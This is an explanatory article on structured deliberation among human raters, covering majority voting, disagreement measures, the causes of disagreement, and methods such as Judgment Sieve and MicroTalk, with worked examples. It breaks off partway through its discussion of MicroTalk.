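# Structured deliberation among human raters: when discussion improves judgments and when cases stay unresolved

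## What rater deliberation is and how its results are judged

Structured deliberation is a method for handling disagreement among people who judge the same material. A rater is a person who assigns a label, score or estimate to a case, which is a single item such as a sentence, a medical image or a question about a future event. Raters usually work alone, and whoever collects their answers combines them afterwards. In structured deliberation, raters also exchange reasons, under set rules about order, turns, timing and how the exchange ends, and then judge again. Panels of doctors and forecasters have worked this way for decades. More recently, researchers have tried it with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

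### One sentence, three raters

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) gave crowdworkers a sentence about American reluctance to push for compromise in a negotiation, which says that "Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice" show little interest in the matter. The workers had to decide whether the sentence supports the claim that Bush lived in the United States. The labelling rules make this harder than it looks. "Lived in" means more than a visit, and working in a place is not enough, but raters may assume that anyone who has held national office lived in that country. They may use only what they can infer from the sentence, not what else they know about Bush. Under these rules, the correct label is yes.

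The three raters in this example are invented, but the reasons given by Raters A and B come from the study. Rater A answers yes because a man with a secretary of state must hold national office. Rater B answers no because Bush might be the leader of another country in the negotiation. Rater C also answers no because nothing in the sentence is about where anyone lives. The majority label is no, which is wrong.

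The raters then discuss the case in writing. Each writes a comment explaining their label, reads the other two comments and writes another. A points to the words "his secretary of state" and to the rule about national office. B rereads the sentence and finds the other-country reading far-fetched. C accepts that Bush held office but still thinks that assuming a residence is different from inferring one. Finally, each rater labels the case again without seeing the others' new answers. A and B now answer yes and C still answers no, so the majority is now right but the group is still split.

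In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had raters label independently, discuss in two rounds of text chat in groups of up to three, and then privately submit a revised answer, which could be "irresolvable". Other designs involve less interaction. In MicroTalk, a rater read one written counterargument from an earlier rater, with no chat, and could then change the answer.

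### What voting does well and where it fails

The usual alternative to all this is aggregation, which means combining several answers into one by a rule such as averaging or majority vote. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, describe the majority vote as standard practice in crowdsourcing, where people hope that it will lead them to the correct label. There is a mathematical reason for the hope, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that every rater is right with the same probability p, and that one rater's being right has no bearing on whether another is. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its chance of being right is

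p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

This comes to 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%, for raters who are each right 60% of the time, and 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, for raters who are each right 40% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

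Extra votes make the majority more accurate when raters are usually right and less accurate when they are usually wrong. Suppose three raters, each right with probability p, have split 2–1 and two more join. The new raters can overturn the majority only if both vote against it. They correct a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)². These probabilities are 14.4% and 9.6% when raters are 60% accurate, and the reverse when they are 40% accurate. With an unlimited number of raters, the majority is almost certain to be right at 60% accuracy and almost certain to be wrong at 40%.

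Few people are worse than a coin toss at judging in general. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that someone who is right more often than not over a broad range of questions is presumably wrong more often than not on some narrow types, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. A realistic batch of cases contains both sorts, so a majority vote can help less than the raters' average accuracy suggests. Suppose 60% of the cases are straightforward and each rater gets 90% of them right, while the other 40% are misleading and each rater gets only 15% of them right. Average accuracy is then 60%, and a majority of three is right only about 61% of the time. With many more raters, the figure falls back towards 60%, because the majority gets nearly all the straightforward cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

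Drapeau and colleagues picked sentences that earlier raters had found hard. The majority vote on these sentences settled after three or four raters, and adding more votes did not correct wrong majorities. More sophisticated ways of combining votes have trouble with the same cases. A common family of methods weights each rater's votes by an estimate of that rater's reliability. Without known answers, these methods have to estimate reliability largely from agreement, so when most raters share a mistake, the mistaken raters look reliable.

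An argument can avoid this problem, because a rater who has understood the case can change other people's answers instead of being outvoted. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025), in *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, list three failures of voting that successful deliberation reduces. Voting overcounts widespread evidence, since a fact that everybody has seen influences every vote. It neglects inequality of evidence, because a rater who studied the rules gets one vote, the same as a rater who skimmed them. It also neglects complementary evidence. If one rater has noticed the words "his secretary of state" and another remembers the rule about national office, neither knows enough to label the Bush sentence correctly, and counting their votes doesn't combine what they know.

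### The case against talking

Condorcet's result depends on independence, which raters can easily lose through discussion. If two of three 60% raters simply adopt the third's view, the group is right 60% of the time, instead of the 64.8% that a majority vote of independent raters would achieve. Even raters who never meet tend to make the same errors, because they see the same evidence, speak the same language and work from the same instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls such influences common causes. Discussion therefore starts from answers that are already somewhat correlated, and the worry is that it increases the correlation.

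The loss is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Suppose three people guess 80, 100 and 150 for a quantity that is really 110. Their average is exactly right because their errors cancel. They then see one another's guesses and all settle on 100. Two of them are now much closer to the truth and the third is no further away, but their average is off by 10. This happens because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses, which goes from 867 − 867 = 0 before the exchange to 100 − 0 = 100 afterwards. Social influence improves the group's estimate only if it reduces the individuals' average squared error by more than it reduces the variance of their guesses.

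Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times per question, and were paid only for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or, in a control condition, nothing. Seeing other people's estimates strongly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the group's error, yet it made the students more confident.

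I think this experiment counts less against deliberation than people sometimes suppose, because the students exchanged numbers without giving reasons. It shows the effect of conformity when nobody can explain their answers.

The effect also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when the first estimates formed a symmetrical bell shape. More commonly, a few guesses were far too high, and groups then did better if some members had more influence than others. Those few guesses pull up a plain average, but a member with extra influence is unlikely to have made one of them.

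### Measuring disagreement

To compare cases, researchers need a number for how divided the raters are. For a label with two values, a common choice is binary entropy. If p is now the share of raters who chose one of the labels, then

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when the raters split evenly. For five raters who split 3 to 2, p is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.442 + 0.529, or 0.97. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.72, and a 5 to 0 split gives 0, taking 0 × log₂ 0 as 0. Schaekermann and colleagues compared two tasks and found a mean entropy of 0.85 for deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic and 0.61 for sentences like the one about Bush.

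Entropy doesn't measure which side is right. In the invented trio, it is 0.92 both before and after the discussion, although the majority has moved from the wrong label to the right one. With few raters, it is also only a rough estimate of disagreement among all possible raters. If 80% of all possible raters would answer yes, five picked at random will still be unanimous about a third of the time, giving the case an entropy of 0.

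### Four outcomes

*Correctness* is the degree to which answers match ground truth, the answer that a study treats as correct. Ground truth comes from official rules for the Bush sentence and from later events for a forecast. Some cases may have none, as Zhang and colleagues argue for toxic comments online. They distinguish reducible disagreement, which shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which remains. Even where ground truth exists, measured correctness depends on whether a study scores individual answers or the group's answer. In the trio, individual correctness rose from one in three to two in three, while the majority answer went from wrong to right.

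A case is *resolved* when all members of a group give the same answer after discussion, whether or not that answer is correct. It is *unresolved* when they still differ or when at least one of them declares it irresolvable.

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, give a small example in which discussion leads a group to the wrong choice. Nine pieces of evidence bear on the choice, five for the better option and four for the worse. Each of three idealised raters knows three pieces and favours whichever option has more support among them. Two raters know two pieces for the better option and one for the worse, so the better option leads by two votes to one. The third rater then shares two pieces for the worse option that the others had not seen. Both now count three pieces for the worse option and two for the better, and switch. Discussion ends with all three favouring the worse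 option, because in this model only people who disagree with the majority share evidence.

The failure in the example can also happen in large groups. Bauer and Haret prove that a very large group almost certainly ends up wrong if each member starts with no more pieces of evidence than exist for the worse option (they assume an odd number per member). The dissenters make all the evidence for the worse option public, and nobody knows enough evidence for the better option to outweigh it. If members start with more, the group almost always ends up right, except in a narrow range that the proof doesn't cover. Either most members still favor the better option after hearing the dissenters' evidence, or the few who do become the new minority and share all their evidence for it. Real raters can reject a bad argument or give a good one extra weight, which the model's raters cannot, so the result is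 better evidence that the danger exists than of how common it is.

*Contribution diversity* is the number of different arguments or ideas in a discussion. In the nine-piece example, only two pieces came up, both on the same side. Studies measure contribution diversity in different ways. Bauer and Haret measure what members know before they speak, as the share of all the evidence for an option that at least one member holds. A group can score well on this measure and still have a narrow discussion if members keep some of that evidence to themselves.

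*Perceived deliberative quality* is the participants' own rating of how well people gave and weighed reasons. The three raters whose discussion led them to the worse option could honestly rate it highly, since the dissenter offered relevant evidence and the others listened and changed their minds. Confidence is no better a guide to correctness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the confidence of human judges who discussed a question together rose from 66% to 71%, while their accuracy stayed at about 63%.

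A good discussion can also leave a case unresolved. Suppose three raters have to decide whether a glowing five-star review of a broken umbrella is sarcastic. They quote the lines that struck them, concede points to each other and discover that they understand sarcasm differently. One counts any ironic exaggeration, while another requires contempt for the product. The instructions contain no definition that would settle the question, so there is no ground truth to score the result against. All three keep their original answers, and all three think the discussion was excellent. Livelier participation doesn't guarantee agreement either. In the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, groups whose members contributed equally were less likely to resolve a case than groups in which some members wrote much more than others.

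## Choosing which cases to discuss

Discussing a case costs much more than rating it again. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had 100 cases and paid 40 crowdworkers $20 each for an hour of online discussion, or $8 a case. Separate ratings from five people cost them $2.50 to $3.50 a case. The extra money is wasted if discussion can't fix the cause of the disagreement. Three people could argue for an hour about whether the comment "Nice one, genius" is an insult, but reading the comment it replies to would probably settle the matter in seconds.

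### Four causes of disagreement

*Slips and misreadings* are mistakes that a rater would admit to on a second look, such as clicking the wrong button or missing an insult buried in a long comment. *Missing context* means that the case contains too little information, as with "Nice one, genius". *Unclear rules* leave raters with enough information but no instructions for what to do with it. The raters who disagreed about the broken umbrella had this problem, because nobody had told them whether sarcasm requires contempt. *Differing values* can divide raters who have made no mistake and have all the information they need, because the task requires a judgment that depends on their beliefs or experience.

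Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, illustrate differing values with a task in which raters separate factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. Nearly everyone should call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual. But Kraus and Kroll expect raters to split, partly according to where they come from, over a sentence about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!" The type of task is therefore a clue to why raters disagree. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake, but they can disagree about whether a remark is sexist without either making a mistake.

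Researchers use conflicting names for these causes. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They call unclear rules "ambiguity" and missing context "impossibility", whereas Chen and Zhang use "ambiguity" mainly for missing context. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people rate the safety of chatbot replies, has no separate category for missing context.

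| Cause | Harvey and colleagues | Oesterling and colleagues | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or misreading | Error | Operational failure | A second look, better training |
| Missing context | Impossibility | None | More information, or dropping the case |
| Unclear rules | Ambiguity | Policy ambiguity | Clearer rules |
| Differing values | Subjectivity | Value pluralism | Disputed |

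Discussion helps most when the rules are unclear, because raters who explain their answers can find what the rules leave out and propose a rule to cover it. It is a slow way to find misclicks, and raters who lack the context to judge a case can only combine their guesses.

When raters disagree because their values differ, Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions, while Oesterling and colleagues call for deliberation about how to accommodate the different views. Kraus and Kroll would record the split and use it as data. They warn against trying to define such disagreements away, and retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers focused on getting raters to agree and succeeded, but their results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

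Disagreements often have several causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) gives the example of ambiguous language that different groups read in systematically different ways. Misjudging the cause can be unfair to the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers often treated low agreement as proof of error and refused to pay many raters, although such widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear or impossible.

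### Ruling out mistakes

Slips are the easiest cause of disagreement to remove, because raters can often correct them without talking to anyone. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three raters answered a series of questions about what Reddit comments imply, such as whom a comment targets and whether it criticises that person's behaviour or character. For 47 English comments, the raters then reviewed their answers alongside the other raters' answers, corrected their mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements.

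Mistakes caused the disagreement on 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. In many other disagreements, the raters' answers were compatible. For a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, one rater recorded the implication that Muslim Turks came to harm, while the others recorded criticism of President Erdogan or his government. The comment implied both, and the raters accepted one another's answers as equally correct. Before the recheck, all three raters gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they fixed their mistakes and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question.

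This is a small sample, and the raters were experts who already agreed about whether each comment was potentially toxic. They could also see when they were outnumbered, which may have led some of them to call a defensible answer a mistake. Asking raters to judge the case again without seeing anyone else's answer would avoid this problem, since they are unlikely to repeat a random slip but should repeat a considered opinion. Harvey and colleagues report that researchers rarely run this check, with only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large computational linguistics archive giving a figure for how consistent raters were with themselves. The check is also imperfect because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, raters' beliefs change over time and the same person may score a borderline comment differently on different occasions.

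### Inferring a rater's rules from labels

Oesterling and colleagues tried to infer how raters differ without asking them. They used an existing dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The users often tried to provoke a harmful reply, and the raters judged only whether the chatbot's reply was safe.

The method starts with a list of features that a conversation might contain, such as a false claim presented as fact or a follow-up question from the chatbot. A language model marks which features are present in each conversation. For each rater, a program then looks for a short set of rules that reproduces the rater's labels, in the form "unsafe if it contains X and Y, or if it contains Z". Any conversation that matches none of the rules counts as safe. The researchers then compare these rules with a set fitted in the same way to labels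 from safety experts. A rule that appears only in the rater's set shows where that rater disagrees with the experts.

To check that the method could recover a known difference, the researchers had a language model label texts twice, first with instructions to treat weapons as safe and then with instructions to treat drugs as safe. The rules fitted to the first set of labels relied on features related to drugs and not weapons, and the reverse was true for the second set.

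In the human data, some raters marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, even when the chatbot replied safely. This is an operational failure because they were judging the wrong thing. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers classified the disagreement as policy ambiguity. To look for value pluralism, the researchers fitted rules to the majority labels of different demographic groups. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

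The researchers say the method shows "which annotators disagree on what, but not why", which limits its use for choosing cases to discuss. One rater might object to a change of subject because she thinks the instructions require a refusal. Another might know that the instructions don't require one, but object because she believes that leaving a falsehood unchallenged is harmful. If the two give the same labels, the program will fit the same rules to both. Changing the subject appears in the study both as an example of policy ambiguity and in the flat-Earth example of value pluralism. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between the two categories is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. They also don't claim that belonging to a demographic group causes anyone's judgments.

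Someone still has to ask the raters for their reasons, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The fitted rules are more useful for finding misunderstood instructions and choosing which kinds of case to ask about than for deciding whether a dispute is about values.

### Judgment Sieve

Chen and Zhang sort cases by measuring how unsure each rater is. People are bad at estimating their own confidence, so raters mark a range on a scale instead of giving a single score, and an unsure rater marks a wide range. The screen shows examples already placed on the scale, and the rater moves a slider to mark the lowest and then the highest acceptable position for the new case.

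If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a case's ambiguity score is the average width of its ranges. The disagreement score depends on how much the ranges overlap. Since wide ranges overlap more by chance, the formula corrects for width. Rater A's agreement with rater B is

(length of the overlap ÷ width of A's range) − width of B's range.

Each rater's total is the sum of these values over all the other raters. The disagreement score is the negative of the average total, so higher scores mean more disagreement.

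Suppose two raters place a comment at 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9. The ambiguity score is 0.6. The ranges overlap by 0.5, so each rater's agreement with the other is 0.5/0.6 − 0.6, or about 0.23, and the disagreement score is about −0.23. Both raters are unsure, but their ranges are compatible. If they instead choose 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9, the ambiguity score falls to 0.2 and the disagreement score rises to 0.2.

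The formula can understate disagreement when raters are very confident. Two raters who choose 0–0.05 and 0.95–1 disagree almost completely, but their disagreement score is only 0.05. Two who choose 0.1–0.6 and 0.5–1 partly agree, yet they score 0.3. When ranges don't overlap, the score depends only on their widths, not on the distance between them. Anyone using the score to select cases should therefore look separately for narrow ranges that are far apart.

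The workflow, as Chen and Zhang tested it, goes like this:

1. Several raters mark ranges for each case, and the system computes both scores.
2. If the ambiguity score is above a threshold, the case gets more context.
3. If it isn't, but the disagreement score is above its own threshold, the case goes to discussion. New raters mark their ranges, see one another's and talk in a live chat. They then write a general guideline that would prevent similar disagreements.
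4. The context becomes part of the case, the guidelines become part of the instructions, and raters judge again. The process can repeat until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

Chen and Zhang put context before discussion because earlier research suggested that discussion often fails when information is missing. They accept that discussion may sometimes be better first, for instance when moderators have to talk about a developing news story to find out what evidence they need.

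The experiment tested the two remedies, added context and guidelines from discussion, on 50 pairs of words, which raters scored for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which raters scored for toxicity. The context was a sentence using each word in a pair, or the comment that a Wikipedia comment replied to. Discussions produced six guidelines for word similarity and five for toxicity. New raters then judged all the cases with either the context or the guidelines, so the experiment measured whether guidelines helped people who had not taken part in the discussions. The results below are for the most uncertain tenth of cases.

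| Remedy and cases | Word similarity | Comment toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity after added context, in the most ambiguous tenth | 21.4% lower | 25.7% lower |
| Disagreement after new guidelines, in the most disputed tenth | 22.2% lower | 11.2% lower |

A tenth of 50 cases is only five, each with about five ratings per condition. Cases picked for extreme scores also tend to look less extreme when measured again, even if nothing has changed. The experiment offers some protection against this, because fresh raters also judged the same cases with the other remedy. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous cases, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement in the most disputed ones. If remeasurement alone had caused the reductions, they should have appeared with either remedy.

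Applying the same remedy to every case worked less well. Context reduced average ambiguity, but average disagreement rose by 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, though neither increase was statistically significant. With guidelines, both averages were slightly higher than before, but not significantly. Many guidelines, such as one stating that comments about policies rather than people aren't toxic, were too narrow to help with other cases.

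Chen and Zhang then simulated the full workflow by combining ratings they had already collected. They used the ratings with context for the most ambiguous tenth of cases, the ratings with guidelines for the most disputed tenth of the rest, and the original ratings for everything else. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but neither drop was statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence that context suits ambiguous cases and guidelines suit disputed ones, but weaker evidence that sorting cases this way improves a whole dataset.

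None of these figures measures correctness. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when raters saw the sentence "He sat on the bank of the river", presumably because most had been thinking of a financial bank. Chen and Zhang consider this result useful because it exposed real uncertainty. If the sentence had convinced everyone to think only of rivers, both scores could have fallen while the raters confidently judged the wrong meaning. Guidelines can also reduce disagreement without making judgments more correct. One group decided that antonyms such as "light" and "dark" count as similar, but another group could have decided the opposite and reduced disagreement just as much.

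### A two-point gap

A much simpler rule needs only ordinary scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of how demanding test questions are, to check an AI model's ratings against them. Five of the researchers rated 900 items, with three people scoring each item from 0 to 5, where 5 meant "5 or above". If the highest and lowest scores differed by two points or more, the raters discussed the item until they reached a consensus. Otherwise, they took the majority vote.

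The cutoff suits groups of three because when three whole-number scores are no more than one point apart, at least two must be the same, so there is always a majority. With a wider gap, all three scores might differ, as with 1, 2 and 4, and a vote would produce no majority.

In discussion, the raters found that some of them had misread words or technical terms, mainly those who didn't use English in daily life. Some items were beyond a rater's expertise, and cultural differences affected others, especially on scales about knowledge. A few scores made no sense even to the raters who had given them, possibly because they were tired, since rating 50 items on a single scale usually took 30 to 60 minutes. Unclear rules were not among the causes they found, perhaps because the team had already revised the instructions several times. Agreement was also high before any discussion, averaging 0.83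 on an index where anything above 0.7 generally counts as good. A project with vaguer instructions would probably have more large gaps between scores, and more of them would come from the instructions.

### Sorting ten cases

The following example combines a score gap with a recheck and a simplified version of Judgment Sieve. Three raters score ten invented comments for toxicity from 0 to 5, and each also marks the lowest and highest scores they would accept. If the scores are less than two points apart, the comment gets the majority score. Otherwise, each rater scores the comment again without seeing the others' answers. If the gap remains and the acceptable ranges are at least two points wide on average, the raters get more context and score the comment once more. Any comment that still has a gap of two points or more goes to discussion.

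| Case | First scores | After recheck | Average range width | With context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | | | | Vote: 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | | | | Vote: 1 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 5 | | | | Vote: 5 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 4 | | | | Vote: 3 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | | | Vote: 0 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | | | Vote: 4 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 1, 1, 2 | Vote: 1 |
| 8 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 2.7 | 0, 3, 4 | Discuss |
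| 9 | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 4 | 0.7 | | Discuss |
| 10 | 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 5 | 0.3 | | Discuss |

In case 5, a rater had clicked the wrong end of the scale, and in case 6 a rater had missed an insult in the last line. Case 7 turned out to be banter between friends. Case 8 is a rude reply to a racist post, but knowing this didn't settle whether such replies count as toxic. Case 9 quotes a slur to criticise it, and the rules don't mention quotations. Case 10 mocks a religious belief.

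At $8 a discussion, discussing all ten cases would cost $80, and discussing only the nine without a unanimous score would cost $72. Applying the two-point gap rule alone reduces the number of discussions to six, which would cost $48. Applying the full set of rules reduces it to three, which would cost $24.

But the extra steps also cost money. If each recheck costs as much as a new rating, about 70 cents at Chen and Zhang's rates for comments, the 18 rechecks and six new scores with context add $16.80. The full rules then cost $40.80, only $7.20 less than using the gap alone, so most of the saving comes from the simplest rule. Finding the context for two cases could easily use up that $7.20.

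The rules also don't distinguish case 9 from case 10. Both have confident raters and a large gap, but a new rule about quotations might settle case 9, while the raters in case 10 may simply have different values. No rule here would catch a mistake in case 1 if all three raters had failed to recognise a coded slur. To find such errors, someone with the relevant knowledge would have to check a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

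## Exchanging arguments about cases that have a right answer

A rater who is right but outnumbered can win a discussion if her explanation shows the others why she is right. Psychologists call an answer *demonstrable* if someone who has found it can show others that it is correct. Laughlin and Ellis, who studied how groups solve mathematical problems, set out conditions for this in 1986. The member with the right answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and the others need to know enough to recognise a correct solution. Arithmetic usually meets these conditions, but the dispute about the sarcastic umbrella review doesn't, because the three raters had no shared definition to argue from.

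### Why a correct minority can win

The standard example is a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Few people work this out on their own, but most can follow the explanation.

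Only 10% to 20% of people solve the task alone, as Trouche, Sander and Mercier recount in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). When people discussed it in small groups in Moshman and Geil's 1998 study, 70% to 80% solved it. Later experiments found smaller but still large differences. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) reported 9% for individuals and 50% for groups, and Mercier and colleagues (2016) reported 20% and 63%.

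Psychologists describe such results with the phrase "truth wins", meaning that a group adopts the right answer if even one member has understood the problem. Suppose each of n members has the same probability p of solving it, independently of the others. The group then succeeds unless everyone fails, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For five people who each have a 20% chance, this comes to 67%. A majority vote of the same five people would be right only 6% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, the formula gives 41%, which is well below what Moshman and Geil found. Some of their groups probably worked out an answer that no member would have found alone.

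In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the correct but surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### Arguments or confidence

"Truth wins" may occur because groups follow whoever sounds surest rather than the best argument, since people who are right also tend to be more confident. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) found some support for this when pairs solved easy mathematical problems together. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, and seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer.

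Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by removing confidence from the exchange. They gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. After answering, each student read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no tone of voice and no phrases like "it's obvious". Students switched on 18 of the 40 occasions when they had a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and on none of the 35 occasions when they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

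A larger online experiment with 215 people used a logic puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people reply that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of the 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one after reading one argument for it, and 62 of those could then explain it. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to change their minds (42% of the more confident half did, against 36% of the less confident half, a difference that was not significant).

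Trouche and colleagues then tested whether people were following the logic and not just the wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct, and showed readers the same argument, which was now invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer was persuaded by it.

Face-to-face discussion gives confident people more chance to dominate, so the team also had 98 Swiss students discuss the puzzle about Linda in groups of three to five. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which at least one member had solved it alone adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member in four of them had got it wrong. Three other groups solved it although no member had done so alone.

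Trouche and colleagues excluded one group from these figures. A member had found the official answer, but the group rejected it, arguing that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither "married" nor "not married". Trouche and colleagues considered this argument defensible. Even in a logic puzzle, a member can demonstrate the right answer only if the group agrees on what the words mean.

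An experiment with 10-year-olds found a different kind of exception. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. He has spent €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many children said €10, because he seems to lose €10 by buying back for €80 what he sold for €70. Of the 13 groups with a member who had solved this problem, only eight adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other arithmetic problems. The children who had solved it could explain their own sum, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they couldn't explain what was wrong with the one that gave €10. If so, persuading a group may require explaining why the wrong answer is wrong as well as why the right one is right.

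Trouche and colleagues made sure that a right answer to their puzzles nearly always reflected understanding, mostly by counting it only if the person also gave a valid reason. In a labelling task with yes-or-no answers, a rater can easily be right by luck or for a bad reason, and then has no sound argument to offer the others. If one rater in a group of three has the right label, there is therefore less reason to expect the group to adopt it than if one member had solved a puzzle.

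### Three ways to deliver an objection

Relation labelling, the task in the example about Bush, is a good test of whether argument helps with labels, because raters can quote the official rules. In another example, raters must decide whether the sentence "Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning, from Polonium 210 ..." expresses that Litvinenko lived in London. The rules require more than a visit, so the words "his home" suggest that the answer is yes. Suppose a rater called Maya answers no because she thinks the sentence is about where he died, and the home could have been a flat he rarely used.

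Researchers have tried three ways of challenging a rater like Maya. MicroTalk (Drapeau and colleagues) would show her one argument for yes by an earlier rater. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) would let her chat with a rater who had answered yes. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) would have a chatbot question her about her reasons.

| | MicroTalk | Cicero | Socratic chatbot |
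|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the challenge | A stored argument | A live partner who disagrees | A chatbot's questions |
| Raters in the main test | 116, and 51 who only labelled | 38, and 12 who read stored arguments | 133, with an earlier study for comparison |
| Relation sentences | 10 | 23, in three batches | 40, of which 21 counted towards accuracy |
| Pay | $0.05 for reading and reconsidering | $0.50 for each discussion | $5 for a session with two cases |

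### MicroTalk: one argument from a stranger

MicroTalk has three small tasks. In *Assess*, a worker labels the sentence. In *Justify*, the worker explains the label in a text box. In *Reconsider*, the worker reads an argument for the opposite label and can change the answer. The full system works like this:

1. The first worker labels the sentence and writes a justification, which the system stores.
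2. Workers who agree with the first one only label the sentence, since nobody has yet argued for the other side.
3. The first worker to disagree writes a justification and then reads the stored one. If this worker switches, the system throws the new justification away.
4. Once it has an argument for each side, every later worker labels the sentence and reads the argument against their label.
5. The system combines the final answers.

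At 5 cents a task, five plain votes cost 25 cents. If five workers all agree, the cost is 30 cents, because one justification is added. If they answer yes, yes, no, no, yes and keep their answers, the cost is 50 cents, because two justifications and three reconsiderations are added. Workers could also earn bonuses of 5 cents for a good argument or for a correct final answer.

To test whether argument helps individuals, Drapeau and colleagues used a simpler version in which every worker did all three tasks on ten hard sentences. The counterarguments came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run. Workers who did all three tasks finished with 71% of their labels correct, compared with 59% for a separate group who only labelled.

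More than half of this difference existed before anyone read a counterargument. The workers who had to justify their labels were already 66% accurate when they first answered. Having to write out reasons may have made them more careful. It may also have driven away careless workers. Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although similar shares of both groups dropped out.

Workers were also much easier to mislead than the people who solved the logic puzzles. In an early prototype, almost as many switched from a right answer to a wrong one as from a wrong answer to a right one. Better writing didn't fully solve this. Workers changed 46% of their answers when the researchers wrote the counterarguments and 20% when other workers did, but about the same share of the changes led to the right answer. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference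 just short of statistical significance.

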